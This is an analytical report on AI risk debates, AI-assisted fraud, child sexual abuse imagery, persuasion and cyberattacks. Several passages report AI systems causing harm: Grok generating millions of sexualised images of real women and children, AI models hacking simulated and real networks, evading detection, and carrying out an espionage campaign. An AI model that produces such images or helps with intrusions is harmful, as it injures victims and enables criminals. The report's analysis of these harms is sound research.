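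These are shares of all generative AI papers, many of which have nothing to do with safety, so they do not mean that 96% of companies' safety work is about the future. The keyword list is also a poor guide to misuse, because it includes "phishing" and "disinformation" but has no terms for deepfakes, malware or weapons.

Strauss and colleagues make almost the reverse complaint about misuse, saying that companies' sporadic risk disclosures deal almost exclusively with malicious users and omit the harm that a profitable product can do in ordinary use. Their example is Character.ai, a chatbot company facing lawsuits that accuse it of designing addictive companions that encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. No paper in the sample studied addiction to chatbots.

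Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the work of stopping harmful requests and outputs. By then, Anthropic had described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. Strauss and colleagues argue that research on safeguards for deployed models had not grown to match.

Critics blame commercial incentives and the philosophy of existential risk for the gaps in research on deployed systems, but counting papers cannot separate the two causes. Paper counts also miss unpublished work, and AI companies' abuse teams, like banks' fraud teams, have reasons to keep their methods quiet.

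*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) gives a very different picture of the field. It reviews 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and sorts them into eight groups by the risk each one addresses. The largest group is about problems with noise and outliers, such as classifiers failing when their input is slightly corrupted. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, contains the papers about existential risk. The review concludes that AI safety is largely an extension of ordinary safety engineering.

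The review's method partly determined this result. Its search included any work on AI or machine learning that mentioned words like "safe", "robust" or "align", which brought in a lot of routine engineering. The search ended on 1 November 2023 and missed most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the writing about superintelligence appears. The review also excluded papers specific to one application, which would remove many studies of fraud.

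The review is still good evidence that AI safety is not only about extinction. It is much weaker evidence about whether anyone is helping the victims of misuse. Making a classifier work on blurred photographs is safety work on present systems, but it does not help someone whose face a stranger has put into a pornographic video.

Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and identified 6,442 on AI safety or AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and 609 as mixed. These similar counts make it hard to argue that safety has taken over the academic field, although ethics research might have grown faster without safety research.

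They also found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers from the same camp, and that 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between camps. The division may be less sharp than these figures suggest, because they classed 51% of researchers with at least two papers as mixed. Even a complete division would not prove that one camp had diverted funding from the other.

A problem is neglected when it gets less effort than it needs, and these studies measure only part of the effort. The effort needed depends on how hard the problem is, so ten good papers might be enough for one problem and a thousand too few for another.

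### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the psychological version of the neglect charge in three online experiments. The experiments took place in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans, and the hypotheses were registered in advance. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how serious they would be.

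In the first experiment, the headlines about catastrophe raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points, when they should have fallen if attention to catastrophe made people neglect those harms. Across the control and headline groups in the third experiment, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones and roughly as serious.

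One exception came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, this difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about deepfakes or bias. But the charge concerns the effect of years of coverage on legislators and funders as well as the public. Participants can also give both dangers the highest rating, while a government has to divide a limited budget between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention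 are diverted.

Swoboda and colleagues divided the political version of the argument into claims about investment, the influence of executives, companies' messages and the focus of legislation. For each claim, they asked whether the effect had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it drew attention from present harms. Investment in generative AI, for example, had grown almost eightfold since 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they considered the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. On legislation, they pointed to Newsom's deepfake bills and to President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered fraud, bias and disinformation as well as larger dangers.

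They concluded that the distraction argument was largely unsupported, which is weaker than showing it to be false, and they accept that some trade-offs may exist. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, whose letter prompted the response from Gebru and colleagues. His affiliation does not make the reasoning wrong, but a neutral group might have examined the weak points more closely.

One weak point in the charge is its account of corporate strategy. Swoboda and colleagues note that executives in industries such as tobacco usually play dangers down, and that a company which played them up would risk attracting regulation. Kayser-Bril agrees about tobacco but thinks AI companies have found it more useful to play dangers up. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* complains that political energy in the United States, Britain and the EU goes to speculative systems, but acknowledges that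 the EU's AI Act also tries to regulate present harms.

A better test would compare what police, regulators and companies' abuse teams spent on present harms before and after 2023 with spending on catastrophic risks. The results would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time.

### Replies to the two charges

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) answers *Nature* with a principle from risk management that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Engineers warned that cold weather could make the space shuttle Challenger's seals fail, but managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's management said its target was one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, whereas engineers thought the real figure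 was about 1 in 100. Price sees no reason not to attend to both present and future risks from AI.

That is a good answer to people who want the subject dropped, but a weak one to Newsom, who was deciding on a law with drawbacks. Restricting an industry is a much greater burden than investigating a danger, so evidence that justifies an investigation may not justify a ban.

Defences take time to build, which is a more practical reply to the charge that safety work is premature. Suppose a hospital needs three years to replace its old software, and experts can be sure of a new hacking ability only one year before it arrives. If the hospital waits until they are sure, it will be exposed for two years. This argument supports resilience more clearly than it supports restrictions on models, because the new software would be useful even if the forecast proved wrong.

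Some safeguards address both current harms and future risks. Gebru and colleagues agreed with several of the pause letter's recommendations, including watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media, although they thought fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's current harms can make other existential risks worse. Brauner and Chan likewise argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction.

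Some safeguards reduce both present harms and the risk of catastrophe, but others address only one, so each has to be checked individually. Account monitoring can catch both fraudsters and people seeking help with a pathogen. Testing whether a model understands nerve agents does nothing for fraud victims, and Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that removing bias from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe.

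Nobody can recall published weights, so the developer of an open model cannot wait for evidence of harm and then add a filter. Özcan and colleagues add that users can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it. They warn against taking the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse to date as evidence of safety.

This reply is a convincing argument that checks must come before release to matter, but it doesn't establish which models need them. Some of the ten most downloaded open text models in mid-2025 were about 400 times as large as others, and a rule for all of them would mostly burden harmless ones. Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, under which developers would release advanced models openly only with credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Much would then depend on what counts as credible evidence, because no developer can prove that its model will never help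 anyone do harm.

### How the charges have aged

In early 2023, AI that could do most of the work of breaking into a computer system was still a forecast. Attackers had it by late 2025, and deployed models have since become much better at hacking. Opponents of rules on AI hacking can still argue that a particular rule is too expensive or would not work, but they can no longer argue that the ability it regulates is hypothetical.

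Some critics of the focus on speculative dangers treated hacking as a near-term risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee said exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee listed cyberattacks among the near-term security risks, along with child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation.

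Some sceptics of superintelligence now take hacking very seriously. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport treats the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models as typical of what people should fear in the near future, "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk". Newport also suspects that much of the companies' irresponsible behaviour comes from a commitment to futurist ideas. This is a new form of the neglect charge. It claims that belief in a grand future makes developers careless today, which surveys of the public cannot test.

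Gebru's description of the systems as faulty and unreliable is now a weaker reason to discount their dangers. Models still make mistakes, but an attacker whose AI fails nine times out of ten can run it a hundred times. Unreliability protects people only where failed attempts are expensive or get the attacker caught.

Other feared harms have not appeared. The earliest trials in biology found no significant uplift, nobody has traced a pandemic to AI, and human extinction remains hypothetical. The forecast about hacking came true, but that is only weak evidence that the others will. A model can test its code in seconds and needs no materials, whereas growing a virus takes a laboratory, skill and weeks of work. The charge that rules are premature therefore still has some merit for biological weapons, though less where a mistake would be irreversible.

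A narrower form of the neglect charge still holds. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) responded to a television interview in which Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus defended Coxon against personal attacks and accepted that AI poses many real risks, but argued that constant talk about the end of the world had made the situation worse.

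A hospital that loses its records to an AI-assisted attack is a present victim of AI, so work against such attacks is no longer a distraction from people and institutions being harmed today. Hacking now meets the demand that a priority be urgent as well as important. Fraud and sexual images made without consent already met it in 2023, because the models available then could be used for both.

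## Fraud, sexual images and political manipulation

Cheap AI models can copy a voice, make a fake nude from a photograph or argue about politics, so none of these harms depends on further progress in the most advanced models. The evidence that AI has added to the harm is strongest for sexual images, patchy for fraud and weak for elections, even though experiments show that AI can change political opinions.

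### Fraud

Voice-cloning software takes a short recording of someone speaking, extracts the features that make the voice recognisable, and reads any text aloud in that voice. Criminals use it to pose as a grandchild in trouble when they phone a grandparent, or as the boss when they phone an accounts clerk. On video calls, they play generated footage or put someone else's face over their own as they speak. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid about $25 million to fraudsters after a video call on which the chief financial officer and other colleagues were all fake.

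Chatbots mainly save scammers labour. In a typical investment scam, a stranger befriends the victim online, introduces a fake trading site and shows invented profits to encourage larger payments. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), most cryptocurrency versions of this scam come from organised groups in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A scammer with a language model can quickly generate thousands of such conversations, each one different.

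In 2025, the FBI received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all reported losses.

| Type of fraud | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
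| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All complaints, including other types | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. The romance row includes calls from someone posing as a relative in distress, the best-known use of voice cloning. These calls cost victims just over $5 million.

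The average AI-related complaint involved a loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than most other types, accounts for 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints, so the higher average doesn't mean that AI doubles what a scam earns. Victims of investment scams lost more on average when they mentioned AI ($145,000 against $119,000), but victims of romance scams lost less ($30,000 against $40,000).

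The true cost of AI-assisted fraud could be well above or below $893 million. Victims who never suspect that a voice was cloned will not mention AI in their complaints, while a complaint with "AI-related information" might be about a scam that merely advertised an AI trading product. Criminals would also have stolen some of the money without AI, so even a perfect count of losses to AI-assisted scams would overstate the losses AI added. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in all investment losses shows that many victims don't realise AI was involved, but the gap would look the same if most of those scammers had used no AI.

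The trend in total fraud doesn't settle the matter either. Reported losses rose by 26% in 2025, but they had risen by about 64% in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The FBI's comparison of complaints from people over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, so its AI total for 2025 can't be compared with those years.

A controlled trial can isolate what the model contributes. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) sent phishing emails to 101 participants and recorded who clicked the link. Generic phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click. Human experts who researched their targets got 54%, and so did an AI system that did the research and writing by itself. When a person checked and corrected the AI's work, the rate was 56%. With about 25 people per group, the trial can't rule out a moderate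 difference between the AI and the experts, but the gap between generic and personalized emails is too large to be due to chance.

An attacker who already employs experts therefore gains few extra clicks from AI, but the emails become cheaper. An attacker who could previously afford only bulk messages might get more than four times as many clicks, though a click is only one step towards a theft.

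### Sexual images of children

The main count of AI-made child sexual abuse material comes from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds such material online and works to get it removed. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports 8,029 realistic images and videos for 2025, 14% more than the year before. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 6,310 images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Of the images for which they recorded age and gender, 98% showed girls.

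The growth rate of AI-generated child sexual abuse material in 2025 depends heavily on what the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) counts. The number of items rose by 14%. The number of reports containing such material rose by 154%, from 193 to 491, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, which is the increase in the headline of the IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM* (2026).

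These figures imply that the charity found about 7,000 still images in 2024 and roughly a third fewer in 2025, before the sharp rise in 2026. Offenders probably did not lose interest in still images for a year. Some may have moved to video, and a single forum with thousands of images can also change an annual total. The increase in video is much too large to explain in this way, and it followed a real improvement in video models. Jacques (2026), in *IWF reports sharp rise in AI‑generated child sexual abuse material online*, reports that 65% of the AI-generated videos fell into the worst category under UK law, compared with 43% of videos made without AI.

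Counts of images do not show how many children are affected. Children in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to stop sexual images of themselves from spreading. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports of images that the children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some may have been made by ordinary editing. Surveys find far more victims. Thorn, an American child-protection charity that also sells detection software, surveyed 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 for *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025). About 1 in 17 said that someone had made a fake nude of them. Most such images probably circulate among classmates and never reach an analyst.

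### Grok in January 2026

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs, put them in bikinis or pose them sexually, and Grok posted the results publicly. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, trace a surge in the account's images to 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

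Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- Conger and colleagues, writing for *The New York Times*, used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, one to find women and one to judge whether the picture was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. Their conservative estimate was that 41% of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 and classed 65% as sexualised, which gave a total of about 3 million. Its definition included men and children, and people in swimwear.
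- AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal clothing in 53%. Women made up 81% of these people.

The last result implies that about 43% of the images showed scantily dressed women, close to the newspaper's 41%. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's higher figure seems to come mostly from its broader definition, so the estimates conflict less than they appear to.

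The figure for children is less certain. The Center found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated a total of 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This goes beyond the evidence, because 23,000 is a central estimate and a picture of a child in swimwear could meet the Center's definition without meeting a legal one. None of the three estimates shows how many of the people were real or had objected, although many victims complained publicly. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images showed a real woman without her consent, that would be 180,000 images in nine days.

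For comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest sites for fake sexual material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. The totals are not directly comparable because videos take more work than pictures. People also had to seek out that site, whereas Grok's pictures appeared on a major social network, often in reply to the woman who had posted the original photograph.

X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, and the number of images dropped sharply. The following week, it said it would block all users from asking the Grok account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis but still showed them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that the limits did not apply to Grok's own app and website. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million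 sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still online on 15 January. Reuters later found that Grok would make sexual images even when users said the subject had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). British and EU regulators opened investigations, and the EU's was still undecided in December 2026.

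The company had put little effort into prevention. Vergnolle cites internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. X's yearly risk reports did not mention Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item".

### Why cheap models do so much harm here

Few steps separate intent from harm when someone uses a model to make fake sexual images. A person who wants to humiliate a classmate needs only a photograph and a few words, and the resulting picture is itself the harmful product. It doesn't have to fool anyone, because an image can humiliate a victim even when everyone knows it is fake. If the first attempt looks wrong, the person can make another in seconds.

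The marginal risk over Photoshop is large because making a convincing fake by hand takes skill and perhaps an hour, which deterred most people with a passing impulse. Conger and colleagues attribute January's surge to publicity and do not mention any sudden improvement in the model. Restrictions then reduced the volume of fakes within days, at least on X. Ease of access can evidently matter as much as the model's quality, and a developer that controls its service can change access quickly.

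### Experiments on political persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest test of AI persuasion. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities recruited 76,977 British adults to talk with 19 models about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after a chat in which the model argued for an assigned position. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

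A chat with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted average agreement by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. A ten-point shift does not mean that 10% of people changed their vote. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word model-written message. Opinions drifted back afterwards, but 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

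In these experiments, giving the model personal information added only 0.4 points on average, though many people worry that AI will tailor its arguments to each voter's personality. Larger models were more persuasive, with ten times the training computation adding about 1.6 points. Facts, or apparent facts, worked best. When the researchers told models to supply plenty of information, the effect rose from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Under that instruction, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions.

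However, the methods that made models more persuasive also systematically made them less accurate. The team used AI and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims. A campaign that trains a model only to persuade people may therefore get one that misinforms them, even if nobody told it to lie.

Such a campaign could use an inexpensive model. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At every turn, they generated at least 12 replies and sent the one it scored highest. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1-8B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching an earlier version of GPT-4o.

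*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. Months earlier, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found only that AI-made content could be as effective as human-written content in experiments, according to heise online's summary, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

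### Elections and influence operations

No one has shown that AI content changed the result of a national election. The most likely reason is that it is hard to get voters to engage with it. Participants in the experiments were paid to start a political conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, but most people ignore strangers who want to argue about politics online.

Suppose an influence operation gets 1 in 200 voters into such a conversation a month before polling day. If the conversation immediately shifts their opinions by 10 points and 40% of that shift lasts, average opinion across the electorate moves by 0.02 points. An operation that reached half the electorate would move it by 2 points, enough to matter in a close race. Outsiders can rarely reach that many people, but hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. Whoever controls a popular chatbot could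 therefore have far more influence than a foreign government with a thousand fake accounts.

Studies of actual elections have mostly examined AI-generated content rather than its effect on votes, because nobody can rerun an election without it. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan judged that half of the deepfakes, which were from 2024, had no deceptive intent, and that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. This fits their general view that AI adds little to misinformation, but it doesn't show how many people believed the deepfakes. The review also covers a period before AI could out-argue champion debaters.

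Developers report a similar lack of reach. In May 2024 OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models to write posts and comments, including campaigns from Russia, China and Iran. None scored above 2 on a six-level scale of how far an operation spreads. OpenAI has an interest in low scores, but outsiders could look up many of the accounts, so large audiences would have been hard to hide. A more serious weakness is that companies may catch only the clumsy operations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with voters. Private chats have no public view counts, so their reach is much harder to check than a post's.

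### What the counts miss

A company's threat report covers only the misuse the company caught on its own service. If the company bans 50 accounts one year and 100 the next, misuse may have doubled, or its detectors may have improved. A banned scammer who switches to an open-weight model may steal as much as before but no longer appears in the company's figures. Companies also choose which cases to publish, and few say how many accounts they examined, so readers cannot work out the rate of misuse.

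Counts that rely on victims have a different flaw, because they can fall as the technology improves. If voice-clone scams double while the share of victims who recognise the clone drops from 40% to 10%, complaints mentioning AI fall by half.

Incident databases such as the AI Incident Database draw heavily on news stories, so a year with little press coverage can look safe. Journalists could count Grok's pictures in January because its account posted them publicly, but nobody outside xAI could count what people made privately in the app. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* reports that the IWF linked the app to sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13. A database that logs the whole Grok affair as one incident gives it the same weight as a single faked advertisement.

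## Cyberattacks with deployed models

Breaking into a company and stealing its data can take dozens of steps, while making a fake nude can take only one. Evidence on how much AI helps attackers comes from tests on simulated networks and from reports of attacks on real ones. AI models show much more ability in the tests than in most of the reported attacks, so test scores are a poor measure of what criminals are doing now.

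### What a cyber range measures

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers, services and security flaws that experts build for practice attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack by itself. Capture-the-flag challenges are simpler tests of separate skills, in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded on 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag challenges. No model could complete any of them before April 2025.

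A model can have every skill an attack requires and still fail to combine them. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and one mistake ends it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish 19% of its attacks. At 99%, it will finish 72%. Real models can recover from mistakes, so this calculation is too simple, but it helps explain why the success rate on whole attacks can jump when the underlying skills improve only a little.

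AISI's first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The range lacks many of the protections a real company has. Nobody monitors the network or responds to intrusions, the usual defensive software is missing, and the model is not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. The attack also begins after the intruder has gained access. Completing the range therefore shows that a model can take over a small, weakly defended network from the inside.

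### From a weak network to a hardened one

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and finished 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site, but a newer version of the model later did.

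| Range | Model | Complete attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | – | – |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
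| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

With so few attempts, luck could easily explain the difference between three successes and six. It is much less likely to explain twelve successes in twelve attempts, which a model with a true success rate of 75% would achieve only about 3% of the time.

Sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of hacking benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This is a fair objection to calling Mythos unique, but it doesn't make Mythos less dangerous. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI increasingly sees hacking ability as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, developers may find it hard to build a model that is excellent at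 programming but bad at hacking.

Zero Energy, the range in the last three rows, is AISI's hardest so far. It simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers gave the network stronger security controls than The Last Ones had and did not plant a way in, so the models had to find one. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and cost about $50.

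The range took five months to design, build and secure, and AISI had expected it to last much longer. Some coverage contrasted those five months with the five hours, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that this compares the time taken to build a test with the time taken to pass it. Nobody has published the time a team of human experts would need for Zero Energy.

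### What the conditions of the test change

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI reports that in its own tests of attempts to bypass those safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The range measures what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards entirely or stolen the weights. It also indicates what people may be able to do with an open-weight model once one reaches the same level.

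AISI's Zero Energy range had automatic security controls but no security team, so it did not require an attacker to evade detection. A median run lasted more than 15 hours, which would have given a team time to notice the intruder and cut it off. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a separate test by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 52% on evading detection, barely above the 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gains over the older model were larger on simulated network attacks, from 94% to 100%, and on finding and exploiting flaws, from 85% to 100%.

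A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network, which will separately measure how well models can break in and how well they can move around afterwards.

Other conditions made the test different from a real attack, and possibly harder. The models had no internet access. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to navigate but also fewer openings to exploit. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and acknowledges that even GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

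OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it meets either of two tests. The first is finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI thinks its results support the "Critical" rating of both Astra models, particularly on the second test. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

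The two findings look contradictory mainly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. Zero Energy followed many good security practices, yet nobody was watching it. A company's safety policy or a law that uses the word should specify whether a hardened target has people who respond to alarms. Otherwise, the same model can pass or fail depending on who builds the test.

Despite these reservations, the low cost is worrying. At $168 a run, $10,000 buys about 60 runs. If the attacker broke into only one real network in 20, that would still be three networks, at a little over $3,000 each. Failed runs might cost more than successful ones, and some targets would call the police, but an attacker with that budget could still succeed with a model that usually fails.

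### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented attack with a deployed model is the Chinese state-sponsored campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said it had noticed the activity in mid-September. The attackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Claude did most of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each operation.

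Anthropic considered the automation new, but not the techniques. The attackers relied mainly on security tools that anyone could obtain. Claude also made mistakes that a human spy would probably avoid. Its output sometimes included invented login details or presented public information as secret, so the operators had to check its work.

The evidence that AI did the work is stronger here than in any of the later cases, because Anthropic could read the attackers' exchanges with its model. Outsiders could not, and Anthropic published few technical details that they could check, so they had to take much of its account on trust. The company's incentives are mixed, since a story about spies using Claude is embarrassing but also shows how capable Claude is. The campaign does not show how common such attacks were, because a company sees only the misuse on its own service.

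Later events also suggest that the ability carries over from simulations to live systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies broke into real systems during security tests in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. These break-ins were not misuse, because nobody intended them.

### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

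On 24 November 2026 the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets an AI model run a series of hacking tools and decide what to try next. Developers had built these programs for authorised security testing, but Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers combined them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, adds that some of the attacks caused downtime and others gave the intruders access they could use later.

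The agency said that none of the weaknesses was new, and that the tools the AI agents ran offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already get. But it described the frameworks as "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run.

AI has not produced a new kind of attack, but it could still add substantial harm by letting attackers use known methods against more targets. Suppose 1,000 companies have each left one old password where an outsider could find it. A gang with time to examine only 50 companies will find 50 passwords. If software lets the gang examine all 1,000, it will have 20 times as many possible victims.

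It is harder to judge how much of the rise in attacks is due to AI. The NCSC says more attacks are using AI but gives no figure. Some attackers may have automated break-ins they would otherwise have done by hand. In that case, AI-assisted attacks would rise while the total stayed the same.

The agency's earlier statements make this a real possibility. On 3 November its chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that officials could point to a surge in flaws that software makers were fixing, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency dated the increase in AI-assisted attacks to September. It may have recognised the pattern only as reports came in, or the attacks may have grown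 from such a small base that they did not yet show in the totals.

Japan has figures on breaches, but their link to AI is weaker. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October 2026, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The rise from fewer than 7 reports a day to about 52 is too large to dismiss as ordinary variation. Observers think many of the breaches involved AI, but this has not been established, and the number of reports can jump for other reasons. For example, if an intruder breaks into one company that stores data for 300 others, the regulator may receive hundreds of reports about a single attack. A breakdown by cause and supplier would make the figure much more useful.

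The FBI followed on 5 December with a public warning about campaigns since at least October against organisations around the world, including governments and police forces. The notice refers to "SI-enabled" attacks, where SI stands for "super intelligence". An executive order by the Trump administration directs agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence" (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*).

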